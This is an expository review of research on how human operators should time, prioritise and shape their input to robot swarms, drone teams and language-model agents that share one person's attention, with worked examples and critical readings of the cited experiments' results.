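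Suppose a group of robots is moving along a line towards a point 100 metres away, at a speed always proportional to the distance left. It would start at 100 metres a minute, but the operator now wants it to stop 60 metres from its starting point. If the operator sends the new target at once, the group starts at 60 metres a minute and takes just over four minutes to get within one metre of it. If the operator lets the group head for the old target and sends the new one after 54 seconds, the group is already within one metre of the new target, more than three minutes sooner.

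*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, in which the robots' motion follows equations like the one in this example, and gives an algorithm for finding the best moment to send an instruction. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), people redirected a swarm from one formation to another and learned to approximate the best moment to do so. Displays that showed the swarm's progress towards agreement could improve their performance.

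The evidence that waiting improves a whole mission is less direct. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), also by Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 21 people guided 40 simulated robots searching for 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

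Whenever the operator gave a new direction, each robot interpreted it with some error. The robots then averaged their directions with their neighbours' every two seconds until they agreed. The operator could also tell the robots to keep a suitable distance from one another, but giving this command too early interfered with the averaging.

Each person completed one mission with immediate communication and two with a ten-second delay in each direction. In one of the delayed missions, the display showed the robots' predicted positions.

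| Condition | Direction commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see the effect of one command before they gave the next. They gave fewer commands, and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But people found significantly fewer targets with the delay alone, and adding the predictive display only brought the number back to about what it was without the delay.

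The delay also gave operators out-of-date information, which could have hidden a benefit from waiting. A fairer test would keep communication immediate and vary only the minimum time between commands. The experiment shows that frequent commands can break up a swarm, but it doesn't show that less frequent commands would have found more targets.

Neglect benevolence also affects when the software should ask for help. A swarm that is still turning may cover no new ground for a while, so a rule like the ten-second threshold in Jiang and colleagues' study could make the software call the operator just when an instruction would do harm. The software could instead wait until the robots have settled before asking. This matters little for a team that settles almost immediately, such as the simulated vehicles in OPS-USERS.

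Calculating the best moment to instruct a swarm is demanding because the software must predict how long the swarm would take to settle after an instruction at each possible time. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests that software might estimate the best moment from the time since the last human intervention, how accurately the robots follow the intended direction and how well they stay together. An operator who sees the swarm heading for a cliff should still step in at once.

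## Which agent's request the person should answer first

An agent can minimize its own expected losses and still make the wrong choice for the team. Suppose four agents share one person, who is available in a quarter of all periods. Each agent has finished its other work and sent a question, and it loses one point for every period it waits. While the person is away, an agent can give up 1.5 points to run a search that has a 24% chance of finding the answer. A successful search saves the agent an average wait of four periods, plus the half point it would lose by getting the answer from the person. The expected saving is 0.24 × 4.5, or about 1.1 points. This is less than 1.5, so an agent that considers only its own losses should not search.

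With three other agents waiting, the agent should try to find its own answer. If the agent at the front of the queue succeeds, the others each get an answer four periods sooner on average, which saves another 12 points. The expected saving rises to 0.24 × 16.5, or about 4 points. The expected saving is the same for an agent further back, which has fewer agents behind it but avoids a longer wait itself.

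### How a third task reverses the order

The other agents can also change which question the person should answer first. Wang and colleagues show this with three tasks in their model of agents that can search, ask or work. No agent has other work left, and the person can answer one question per period. A search deducts 0.01 points and shows whether the records contain the answer. Sending a question deducts 0.05 points, and answering it deducts another 0.05.

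| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Task A could be an urgent insurance claim whose terms are probably on file, and task C a matter of taste, such as how the county wants its damage report laid out. While the person answers one agent, the others can search. If everyone makes the best decisions after the first answer, the expected total costs are:

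| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first | Answer nobody at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | n/a | 7.260 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 | 8.935 |

With only A and B, answering A first is better by 0.035 points on average. In either order, the team loses 5.11 points in the first period: 5 for delay, 0.1 for the question and answer, and 0.01 for the search. If the person answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B's search fails and B needs an answer in the next period, losing another 1.1 points. That averages 0.99 points. If the person answers B first, there is a 25% chance that A still needs an answer, losing another 4.1 points, which averages 1.025.

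Task C needs the person whatever happens. The person answers it in the second period if the other agent's search has succeeded, and in the third if it has failed. The team loses 0.5 points if C has to wait the extra period. The chance of this is 90% if the person answers A first but only 25% if the person answers B first, so the expected loss is 0.45 points with A first and 0.125 with B first. That difference of 0.325 outweighs A's small advantage, so the person should answer B first.

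Task C can have this effect even if it is relatively unimportant. With the other numbers unchanged, the order reverses once delaying C by one period loses more than about 0.05 points, even though delaying A by one period loses 4.

Tasks A and B each have the same properties in both situations. A score based only on facts about the person and each task's own urgency, search history and chance of success must therefore rank A and B the same way in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. Any formula has this problem, including one learned from data, unless its inputs also describe the other waiting tasks.

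Such reversals seem to be rare. Wang and colleagues examined 3,942 random sets of three tasks. The third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of the sets, and it changed which of those two the person should actually answer first in only 0.8%. The loss can also be small. In the example, answering A before B is 4% worse than the best order. A simple score may thus be good enough for choosing between questions, but it does not discourage agents from sending too many.

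### Putting a price on sharing the person

A computer can find the best plan for a few tasks by working through every possible situation, but the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy avoids this by solving only small problems exactly:

1. For each task, compute the lowest expected cost if it had the person to itself.
2. For each pair of tasks, compute the lowest expected cost if those two shared the person.
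3. Subtract the two single costs from the cost of the pair. The difference is the price of sharing the person.
4. Estimate the cost of finishing all the tasks by adding up the single costs and the prices of all the pairs.
5. In each period, compare plans for which question to send, which to answer if the person is available, and which agents search or work. Choose the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus expected remaining cost, then repeat in the next period.

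Suppose the person is available in half of all periods, and two agents can't continue until the person answers them. One agent loses 4 points for each period it waits, and the other loses 1. If each had the person to itself, it would wait two periods on average, so they would lose 8 and 2 points, or 10 in total. If they share the person and the urgent request goes first, that agent still loses 8 points, but the other now waits four periods on average and loses 4. The total is 12, so sharing the person loses 2 more points. The points deducted for sending and answering the questions are the same in both cases, so they don't affect this difference.

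In the three-task example, a planner that ignored these prices would estimate the total cost at 7.20 if the person answers A first and 7.235 if the person answers B first, so it would choose A. But C has a sharing price of 0.5 with either A or B, which applies if that other task still needs the person after the first period. The chance of this is 90% if the person answers A first and 25% if the person answers B first. Adding the expected price raises the estimates to 7.65 and 7.36, which are the true costs, so the policy chooses B.

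The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack information. With more tasks, Wang and colleagues prove that the policy's cost is at most twice the minimum if no remaining search can succeed and the person must answer every open question. They have no such general guarantee when searching can still help.

Considering agents only in pairs can hide a bottleneck. Suppose 12 agents each have nine periods of other work left, and the person is always available. Any two of them can get their answers before they run out of work, so every penalty is zero at first, and answering a question now looks no better than answering it later. A version of the policy that postponed questions in such ties would lose 163 points, compared with 114 for the best plan, because the person could not catch up in time. Wang and colleagues' version breaks ties by answering a question immediately, which gives the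 best result here.

### Tests on simulated tasks and with language-model agents

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the best possible plan in 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. The cases varied in the amount of other work, the person's availability, the urgency of the tasks, and the cost and success rate of searching.

| Rule | Average cost above the best plan | Worst case |
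| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without sharing prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% |

The pairwise policy cost 18% to 31% less on average than the three simple rules. Most of that saving comes from weighing search against asking for each task, since the method without prices also comes close to the best plan. Adding prices saved only 1.1% on average, but they matter more as the team grows. In separate simulations, the saving from adding them rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

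The policy also needs good estimates of how often the person is available and how likely a search is to succeed. When Wang and colleagues gave both methods an availability figure that was 0.2 too low, the pairwise policy fell short of the best plan by 0.74% on average and 10.3% in the worst case. The method without prices fell short by less, 0.53% on average and 5.8% in the worst case. When the availability figure is too low, the planner sets its prices too high, which probably makes the agents search too much.

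Wang and colleagues then had language-model agents carry out the work. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit it had not been told. It could extract the suppliers' quotes and calculate costs without knowing the limit. A search returned six documents. These included decoys, such as drafts and outdated versions, and contained the limit only if the search succeeded. A script played the person and always gave the right answer.

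The agents worked in sets of four tasks, with ten sets in each of four settings. These are the average costs:

| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Without prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every period | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Every period | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
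| A quarter of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The last row uses the same costs and probabilities as the four waiting agents at the start of this section. Without prices, the agents never searched and sent all four questions. With prices, they searched 3.6 times per set on average and sent three questions, and the cost per set fell by an average of 11.2%. The reduction varied widely between the ten sets, mainly because the person was available at different times, but the average is close to the 9.4% that the model predicts. When the person was always available, the prices made little or no difference.

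The agents made no mistakes in any of their 640 supplier choices, and they recognised every successful search. The study therefore shows that the policy can coordinate language-model agents whose work fits the model. It doesn't show how well the policy works when an agent accepts the wrong document, or when a person answers incorrectly or picks a different question.

### Methods for robots

Researchers had already worked on a similar problem with robots, where the operator takes control of a robot instead of giving it information. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every robot can finish its tasks alone but works faster on some of them under remote control. The goal is to schedule the operator's help so that the last robot finishes as early as possible.

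Suppose one robot needs 30 minutes to finish its task alone and another needs 40. The operator has time to help only one, and could save the first eight minutes or the second five. Helping the first saves more robot time, but the team would still finish after 40 minutes, whereas helping the second would let it finish after 35. As in the three-task example, the value of helping one robot depends on what the others are doing.

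Cai and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. An exact solver took about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each, and almost five minutes for three robots with 15 tasks each. Their faster method starts with the robot that would finish last and schedules help for the task where it would save that robot the most time without delaying the team. When no further addition improves the schedule, the method removes scheduled tasks that block better ones and tries again. It beat other greedy methods in simulation.

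The method needs to know in advance how long each task takes with and without help. *Online Scheduling of Operator Assistance for Multi-Robot Teams with Uncertain Robot Capabilities* extends the problem to uncertain task times. In *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets*, Dahiya (2023) considers robots that all request an operator's time at once, before they set out. The order matters because the operator time used on one robot's route is unavailable to the next robot. A greedy ordering performed very well compared with the best one.

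Robots also get stuck at unpredictable moments. For this case, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, calculate a number called the Whittle index for each robot. If the robot had to pay a fee for every minute of an operator's help, the index would be the fee at which getting help and going without were equally good. The operators then help the robots with the highest indices.

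If a stuck robot cannot free itself and will need no more help once it is free, its index is proportional to the points it loses per minute while stuck, multiplied by the chance that an operator frees it in the next minute. For a robot that loses 1 point a minute and has a 50% chance of being freed, the product is 0.5. For one that loses 2 points a minute and has a 20% chance, it is 0.4. The operator should help the first robot before the second, even though the second is losing points twice as fast.

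The index is practical for large fleets because the computation grows only in proportion to the number of robots and doesn't depend on the number of operators. It is valid only if raising the imagined fee never changes a robot's best choice from going without help to getting it. Dahiya and colleagues show how to check this condition. In simulations, the index performed close to the best possible policy and better than simpler rules, such as looking one or two steps ahead.

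But the index scores each robot separately, and this kind of score fails in the three-task example. It fails there because the agent on task A may find its own answer while it waits. In Dahiya and colleagues' model, a stuck robot stays stuck until an operator helps, so the example doesn't apply directly to their fleet, although the index isn't guaranteed to be optimal there either. The index suits robots that need rescuing better than language-model agents that can search for their own answers.

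Dahiya and colleagues also assume that operators are identical and that their success rates are known. In Costen, Rigter and colleagues' *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, the operator's performance depends on factors that the system can't observe, such as fatigue or skill. *Multi-robot allocation of assistance from a shared uncertain operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to several robots that share one operator. The robots bid for help, and the mechanism weighs the direct benefit of helping a robot against what the system would learn about the operator.

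Suppose helping a robot with a difficult manoeuvre gains 10 points if the operator is alert and loses 6 if the operator is tired, and both are equally likely. Asking for help then has an expected value of 2 points. If an easier request first revealed whether the operator was alert, the robot could ask for help only if they were, which would raise the expected value to 5. The easier request therefore adds 3 points beyond its own result, and may deserve to go ahead of a request that is more useful in itself but reveals nothing.

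### What happened when software chose for the operator

All these methods assume that the person helps whichever agent the software selects. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) tested that assumption with simulated robots that had to collect objects from a building within eight minutes. The operator chose destinations, corrected routes and helped the robots pick up objects. The team scored a point for each object it brought out and lost one for each robot still inside at the end.

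In an earlier experiment, 16 people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight robots. With eight robots, many people sent too many into the building and then had to rush them out in the last minute. They could have avoided this by leaving some robots unused, but only three of the 16 did so.

The researchers used data from that experiment to model how robots progress with and without the operator's attention, how long the operator spends on each robot, and how long the operator takes to choose the next one. They then searched for the best priorities in each minute of the mission. In the last three minutes, for example, the operator should give low priority to sending more robots in. The model predicted that following these priorities with eight robots would raise the score by almost three points.

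Twelve new participants tried the priorities in three versions of the system. In the manual version, participants chose the robots themselves. The guided version highlighted the recommended robots but left the choice to the participant. In the automatic version, the participant pressed "Next" and the software chose, though the participant could reject its choice.

The predicted improvement did not appear. Scores were slightly lower in the automatic version than in the other two, but the differences were not significant. With only 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

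One reason is that people spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in the automatic version than in the manual one. Operators who choose a robot themselves already know something about its situation, but when the software chooses, they have to work out what the robot needs. The model had used the same time per robot regardless of the order. Its predictions fitted the results once the longer times were entered.

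Such predictions can be fragile. A computer upgrade between the two experiments unintentionally made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average visual search time from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers had to correct the model for this too.

In the guided version, which highlighted recommended robots, people chose a recommended robot about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% in the manual version, without highlighting. Random choices would have matched the recommendations 30% of the time. The highlighting therefore changed only a small share of their choices. Three quarters of the participants did not find the recommendations ideal or important, although several said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed.

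Participants rated their workload lowest in the automatic version, but eight of the 12 liked it least, and eight preferred the guided one. Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide the operator's attention rather than dictate it. The preferences support this conclusion better than the scores do.

### An advising agent for a drone team

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) report in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* better results from advice that the operator is free to ignore. One person supervised six simulated drones that searched a town for missing people. The drones sent alerts when they detected a possible person or got stuck. The operator could also change how the drones searched, for example by adjusting their height or the confidence required for an alert.

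The researchers had too few recordings of human operators to train the advising software, so they created about 1,000 artificial missions by making small changes to the recorded decisions and simulating what would have followed. The software learned from these missions to estimate how well the rest of a mission would go after each possible action. During a mission, it shows the operator the three actions with the highest estimates. Its inputs include the number of open alerts and the operator's speed, so it can rank the same alert differently when the operator is busy.

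Participants flew 20-minute missions with and without the advice, and half of them started with it. With the advice, they found 20% more targets and the drones scanned 26% more of the area. Both differences were significant, but the difference in targets was only narrowly so (*p* = 0.04) on a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The average workload score (NASA-TLX) was 57.5 with the advice and 58.9 without. This difference was not significant, so the advice probably didn't add much workload, though a small increase is still possible.

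Barr and colleagues did not test advice about alerts separately from advice about settings, so it is less clear that answering alerts in a better order caused the improvement. With advice, operators changed the search settings or the difficulty rating of an area 6.75 times per mission, compared with 2.25 times without it. About four of those changes came directly from the advice, so the software was prompting people to make changes they would otherwise have neglected.

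Operators also handled many alerts that were not on the recommended list, partly because the list took a few seconds to update. In an early version, the advice had its own tab, and people often missed it because they felt under pressure to answer the drones. The researchers therefore put the advice and alerts in one list, in different colours.

### When the person answers a different question

Ignoring the recommended order can be the right decision when the person has information that the software lacks. The operators in Barr and colleagues' study received intelligence messages that the software could not interpret, and the duty officer may know that a low-priority task has become urgent. Without such information, the loss depends on which question the person chooses. In the three-task example, answering A instead of B raises the total cost by 4%, and answering C raises it by 7%. Answering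 nobody in the first period raises it by 21%, so a person who is unsure of the order should answer one of the questions.

The loss is larger if the person regularly ignores urgency. In the 864 synthetic cases, always asking did 31% worse than the best plan when the most urgent task went first, and 59% worse when the order was random. So even a rough ranking by urgency is much better than none.

It also matters how well a method recovers when the person doesn't follow the planned order. The pairwise policy replans in every period, so if the person answers C first, it continues with A and B. Cai and colleagues' schedule recovers less well because a robot due for help waits until the operator arrives. If the operator goes elsewhere, the robot may stand idle even though it could have done the task alone. A time limit on that wait, like the one the Friday assistants used, would let the robot continue.

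The theoretically best order may also make the person switch between unrelated subjects. In a study of 39 people who monitored robots, Dahiya found that interruptions had little effect on performance, but those unrelated to the monitoring significantly raised perceived workload and made it harder to switch between tasks. The pairwise policy assumes that an answer takes the same time whatever the person did before. If two questions are almost equally urgent, it may be better to start with the one related to the person's current work.

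## Forms of human input: assigning, approving, constraining and setting goals

How long a request takes and how much it improves the plan also depend on what the person has to do. With the same team, the duty officer could assign every drone by hand, approve or edit a finished plan, set one assignment and leave the rest to the algorithm, or change the scoring rule.

Suppose the officer has just learned of the clinic's five-minute deadline. To assign the drones by hand, the officer must choose among 144 plans. Editing the proposed plan is quicker, but after moving the clinic from drone A to drone B, the officer has to notice that drone B will now reach the school late. If the officer fixes a single assignment, drone B to the clinic and nowhere else, the algorithm reallocates the other three sites and gives the school to drone C, for a total of 65 points. That is two more than when the officer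 entered the deadline in the scoring rule, because drone B can no longer bid for the school.

The deadline has the advantage of still applying if drone B fails before take-off. The fixed assignment no longer applies in that case, so the algorithm sends drone A to the clinic at minute six, when the visit is worthless. With the deadline in the scoring rule, the algorithm would leave the clinic out.

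### How a manual assignment becomes a constraint

*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) built this kind of partial control into max-sum, an algorithm that allocates tasks by passing messages through a network. The network links each drone to every task it could take on, and messages travel along the links in both directions.

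The message from task *j* to drone *i* gives a value for each option *x* open to the drone:

*r*ⱼᵢ(*x*) = max [*U*ⱼ + Σ *q*ₖⱼ].

Here *U*ⱼ is the score from task *j*, which depends on travel time, priority and how well the drones suit the task. The maximum is over the choices of the other drones linked to the task, and *q*ₖⱼ is the latest message from each of them. A drone's message to a task is the sum of the messages from its other tasks, adjusted by a constant. When the messages settle, each drone adds up the messages it has received about each option and picks the option with the highest sum. If the network has no loops, each option's sum corresponds to the best team plan in which the drone takes that option.

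Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of three drones, A, B and C, which the algorithm has sent to points X, Y and Z. The operator wants drone A to go to Y instead. Suppose the flying times in minutes are as follows, and the best plan is the one with the lowest total:

| Drone | To X | To Y | To Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The original plan takes 9 minutes of flying. In Ramchurn and colleagues' system, the operator clicks on drone A and assigns it to Y. The software deletes drone A's links to X and Z, and the other drones have to plan around that assignment. In the best remaining plan, the software sends drone B to Z and moves drone C to X, for a total of 12 minutes. If the operator had simply swapped drones A and B and left drone C where it was, the total would have been 16 minutes.

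Max-sum may not always find the best plan. In this example every drone could fly to every point, so the network has loops and the sums are only approximate. But the method works well when conditions change. If a drone fails, the software removes it from the network and the other drones exchange messages until they settle on a new plan, which the operator can check and modify before putting it into effect.

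This kind of constraint records the operator's choice but not the reason. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a commander who wants a drone to approach from the south because its camera will cover important ground on the way. If that drone fails, nothing in the network favours a replacement from the south.

### Manual and assisted allocation with six drones

Ramchurn and colleagues tested the system with 20 pairs of people, with each pair supervising six simulated drones. One person allocated tasks while the other watched the video feeds for 20 hidden targets. Each pair completed four runs of up to ten minutes. They assigned every drone by hand in two runs, and in the other two they could request plans from max-sum and change them. With each method, the first run went smoothly, but three drones dropped out at unexpected times during the second.

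| Average per run | Manual | With max-sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assignments made by hand, no drop-outs | 27.4 | 5.7 |
| Assignments made by hand, drop-outs | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Tasks completed, drop-outs | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), no drop-outs | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), drop-outs | 31.0 | 29.9 |

According to the abstract, the assisted system reduced workload and improved performance when operators had to replan. The algorithm clearly saved physical effort, as operators using it made 32 fewer mouse clicks on average when drones dropped out and also clicked significantly less when none did. The purpose of the mission was to find targets, but the number found did not differ significantly between the two methods (*p* = 0.64), and neither did the number found per task created.

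The claim of better performance therefore rests on the number of tasks completed. The average more than doubled with drop-outs. However, the standard deviation with max-sum was 8.1, larger than the average, so a few pairs probably account for much of the increase. The difference was significant for tasks that sent a drone to a single point (*p* = 0.041), but not for searches of an area or for both kinds together (*p* = 0.052). Some participants also used point tasks as waypoints to steer drones along a route, so completing more of them does not necessarily mean the team achieved more.

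The evidence that max-sum lowers workload is weaker still. Reported workload was 1.1 points lower with max-sum when there were drop-outs but 6.3 points higher when there were none, so on average people reported slightly more workload with the algorithm's help. Neither the method nor the drop-outs had a significant effect alone, but their interaction was significant, meaning that the algorithm's effect on workload differed between the two situations. Most of that difference comes from the extra workload when there were no drop-outs.

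Practice could also explain the interaction, because pairs always completed the run without drop-outs first. The score of 35.2 comes from their first full mission with max-sum and the 29.9 from their second, when they may have been more used to it. Ramchurn and colleagues varied which method came first but not the order of the two runs within each method. They say varying that order too would have required 80 participants.

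The interviews suggest why fewer clicks did not mean less work. Some participants kept checking the algorithm's next allocation in case they disagreed with it. When they replaced one drone with another, the algorithm rearranged the rest, and sometimes they disliked the new arrangement and changed it too. A constraint saves effort only if the operator accepts what the algorithm does with the remaining drones.

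Participants also found ways to express preferences that the interface did not cover. Some sent two drones to an important area so that one could take over if the other dropped out. Others complained that the algorithm had no information about their priorities and did not avoid areas they had already searched. Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that planners should give people more control over the kind of plan proposed, instead of producing a plan and inviting corrections.

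### Letting the operator change the goals

Clare had tested that idea in 2010 with OPS-USERS and 30 people, each supervising four simulated vehicles. The planner could weigh five goals: covering ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group of ten had a planner with fixed goals, the second group could select one goal at a time, and the third could select any combination. Selected goals had a weight of 1 and unselected goals a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected.

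Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. The orders stayed the same throughout one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, for example from searching for new targets to tracking the known ones.

| Average per mission | Fixed goals | One goal at a time | Any combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets found, constant orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Targets found, changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
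| Share of time busy, constant orders | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Share of time busy, changing orders | 45% | 46% | 41% |
| Changes to the goals, both missions | n/a | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Chat questions answered correctly, changing orders | 70% | 85% | 95% |

Adjustable goals made no significant difference to the targets found, the area searched, the time spent tracking targets or the number of hostile targets destroyed. They also did not change how busy the operators were. The three groups found targets equally well in the mission where the orders changed, and the gap between them appeared when the orders stayed the same. This is the opposite of what one would expect, because adjustable goals should help most when orders change.

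People who could select only one goal at a time changed it more than twice as often as those who could combine several. With only one goal, someone who wants the vehicles both to search and to track has to keep switching. The single goal did focus the team. When the orders gave priority to searching, the single-goal group found 7.0 of the ten targets in the first five minutes, compared with 5.8 for the group with fixed goals and 5.9 for the group that could combine them. But three of the single-goal group's ten members destroyed a target while the orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare could not tell whether the cause was the constant switching, too little training or poor design.

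Clare measured situation awareness partly through questions sent by chat. People who could combine goals answered more of them correctly, but the mission with changing orders had only two such questions, so the 95% and 70% in the table correspond to 19 and 14 correct answers out of 20. Clare also measured how often people correctly relabelled unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them. In the same mission, the group that could combine goals relabelled 90% correctly, and the group with fixed goals 47%.

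A fault in the interface may have widened that gap. The planner with fixed goals kept proposing attacks while the orders forbade them, and operators could refuse only by relabelling the target as unknown. All ten did so at least once, and many never changed the label back. Clare excluded this group from that mission's comparison of targets destroyed, but not from its comparison of labels. The group also did worse at relabelling when the orders were constant, so the fault can't explain the whole difference.

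The experiment involved about 36 statistical tests, enough to produce one or two false positives by chance. Clare notes that few results would survive a strict correction for this. People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence higher, and those limited to one goal at a time changed goals more often. These differences would survive the correction, but the improvement in awareness would not.

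*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012), a later article on the experiment, sounds more favourable than the evidence. Its abstract lists better awareness, more spare mental capacity and fewer interventions among the benefits of adjusting several goals. People who could adjust several goals intervened less than those who could select only one, but there was no such comparison with the fixed-goal group, who could not change their goals.

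Plans made under different goals are hard to compare, because a plan can score worse on the designer's goals when it serves the operator's goals better. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and others in which six people planned drone missions in advance. The best plans, measured by mission time and the value of the targets, came from people who could not change the planner's weights. But those who could change them had also considered risk, which was not part of that measure.

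Clare's experiment also does not show whether operators chose better goals than a careful designer could have fixed in advance. Of its participants, 53% wrote that they wanted to assign particular vehicles to tasks themselves, not only set goals. Ramchurn and colleagues' participants could make such assignments but wanted a way to state their priorities. An interface that offers both would let operators enter lasting priorities as goals and use fixed assignments for exceptions.

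### A simulation in which the human role was an assumption

The person can also take over a robot's work after the software has allocated it. *Should we get involved?* (2025) simulates this for robots that dismantle nuclear facilities. Teams of four, six, eight or ten robots carry out requests made up of tasks such as mapping a room or moving barrels. A robot's chance of failing a task is

(radiation dose + task difficulty) / 200,

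where the dose accumulates from task to task and both quantities can reach 100. A failed task goes to another robot if time remains. Some simulated teams have a central planner, while in others the robots bid for tasks, each offering its own chance of failure.

The simulation has two kinds of human involvement. In "collaboration", the operator takes over a randomly chosen robot and carries out its assigned task, which cuts the task's difficulty to a third. In "intervention", the operator takes over a robot for an unrelated purpose, so its assigned task fails and the software has to reassign that task.

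The researchers ran each combination 40 times. These are the average times in seconds to complete a run's requests, combining both kinds of planner:

| Robots | No human involvement | Collaboration | Intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 263 | 246 | 330 |
| 6 | 247 | 219 | 296 |
| 8 | 242 | 228 | 277 |
| 10 | 240 | 215 | 261 |

Overall, collaboration shortened completion time by about 21 seconds, with about three fewer failed tasks per run. Intervention lengthened completion time by about 43 seconds, with about nine more failed tasks per run.

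The simulation's definitions determine the direction of both results. For example, on a task of difficulty 60, a robot whose dose is 10, including that task, has a 35% chance of failure alone, 15% with the collaborating operator and 100% with the intervening operator. Unlike real operators, the simulated operator never gets tired, makes a mistake or keeps a robot waiting. In the cave run that Robinson and colleagues describe, taking manual control damaged the robots. The simulation also doesn't count any benefit from what the intervening operator uses the robot for, although a real operator would presumably have a reason for taking over the robot.

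The paper's advice to avoid human intervention where possible therefore follows from its assumptions. *Should we get involved?* is more informative about team size. Intervention added 67 seconds with four robots but only about 21 with ten, probably because a larger team is more likely to have a suitable robot free to take over the failed task. Collaboration saved between 14 and 28 seconds, with no clear trend as the team grew. Neither result directly shows who should allocate tasks, because in every version the software had already allocated them before the operator became involved.

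### What happens when the workers are people

In all these studies, a simulated vehicle or robot carried out any valid assignment it received. In Fischer and colleagues' outdoor game about a radioactive cloud, the workers were people, who could ignore an assignment or argue about it. The planner paired them by role, for example a soldier with a transporter to carry fuel.

Fischer and colleagues ran two sessions with headquarters on the loop and two with its coordinators in the loop, approving each assignment.

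| | On the loop | In the loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assignments sent | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by both workers | 47% | 77% |
| Completed | 41% | 72% |
| Targets rescued | 72% | 70% |

When coordinators approved the assignments, far fewer were wasted, but the teams rescued about the same share of the targets. Fischer and colleagues treat the higher acceptance and completion rates as a significant improvement in performance. They also warn that the two trials had different participants and that they improved the interface after the first trial, for example by showing workers their assignment on a map as well as in text. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the approval step.

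In the on-the-loop sessions, workers followed 21 of the 23 assignments (91%) that gave an existing pair its next target. They followed only half of those that required them to change partners after finishing a task, and 22% of those that interrupted a task. They carried out one of the 17 assignments that paired people who were far apart. The planner minimised walking distance but did not account for the time people spend looking for a new partner or arguing about whether to split up. It also replanned for everyone whenever a worker rejected an assignment, so other workers could receive new orders for no visible reason.

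When coordinators were in the loop, they approved 34 of the planner's 45 proposed assignments unchanged and altered 11. One correction used information that the planner lacked. A pair were already on their way to a target, but the planner proposed a new one because they had not both pressed "accept". A coordinator could see them moving in the right direction, so they ticked a box to keep the pair's current assignment and asked for a new plan for everyone else. Ramchurn and colleagues added the same kind of partial constraint to max-sum.

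Another correction, made at the start of a session, went badly. A coordinator called the planner's proposal stupid and replaced three of its four targets with the ones closest to the cloud, reasoning that the team should get the distant ones first. Two players "died" in the radiation, and the team completed only one of the three assignments. The interface checked that each pair had the right roles, but not that the route was safe. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner could simulate an edited plan and show the coordinator the likely outcome before the coordinator approves it.

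At other times the coordinators approved plans quickly and without discussion, which split up pairs unnecessarily. Eight of the 39 assignments they sent received no full response, so the coordinators had to guess from the map whether the workers had refused, missed the message or lost their connection.

Some of these problems, such as quarrels over a change of partner, apply only to teams that include people. But robots can also fail to respond or to carry out a valid plan. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) reports outdoor flight tests of a scheduling system shared by a person and a computer, and uses them to examine the effects of environmental uncertainty and vehicle failures. An operator who fixes an assignment or changes a goal in the field also has to check whether the vehicles are carrying out the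 new plan.

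## How the number of agents changes the best form of human input

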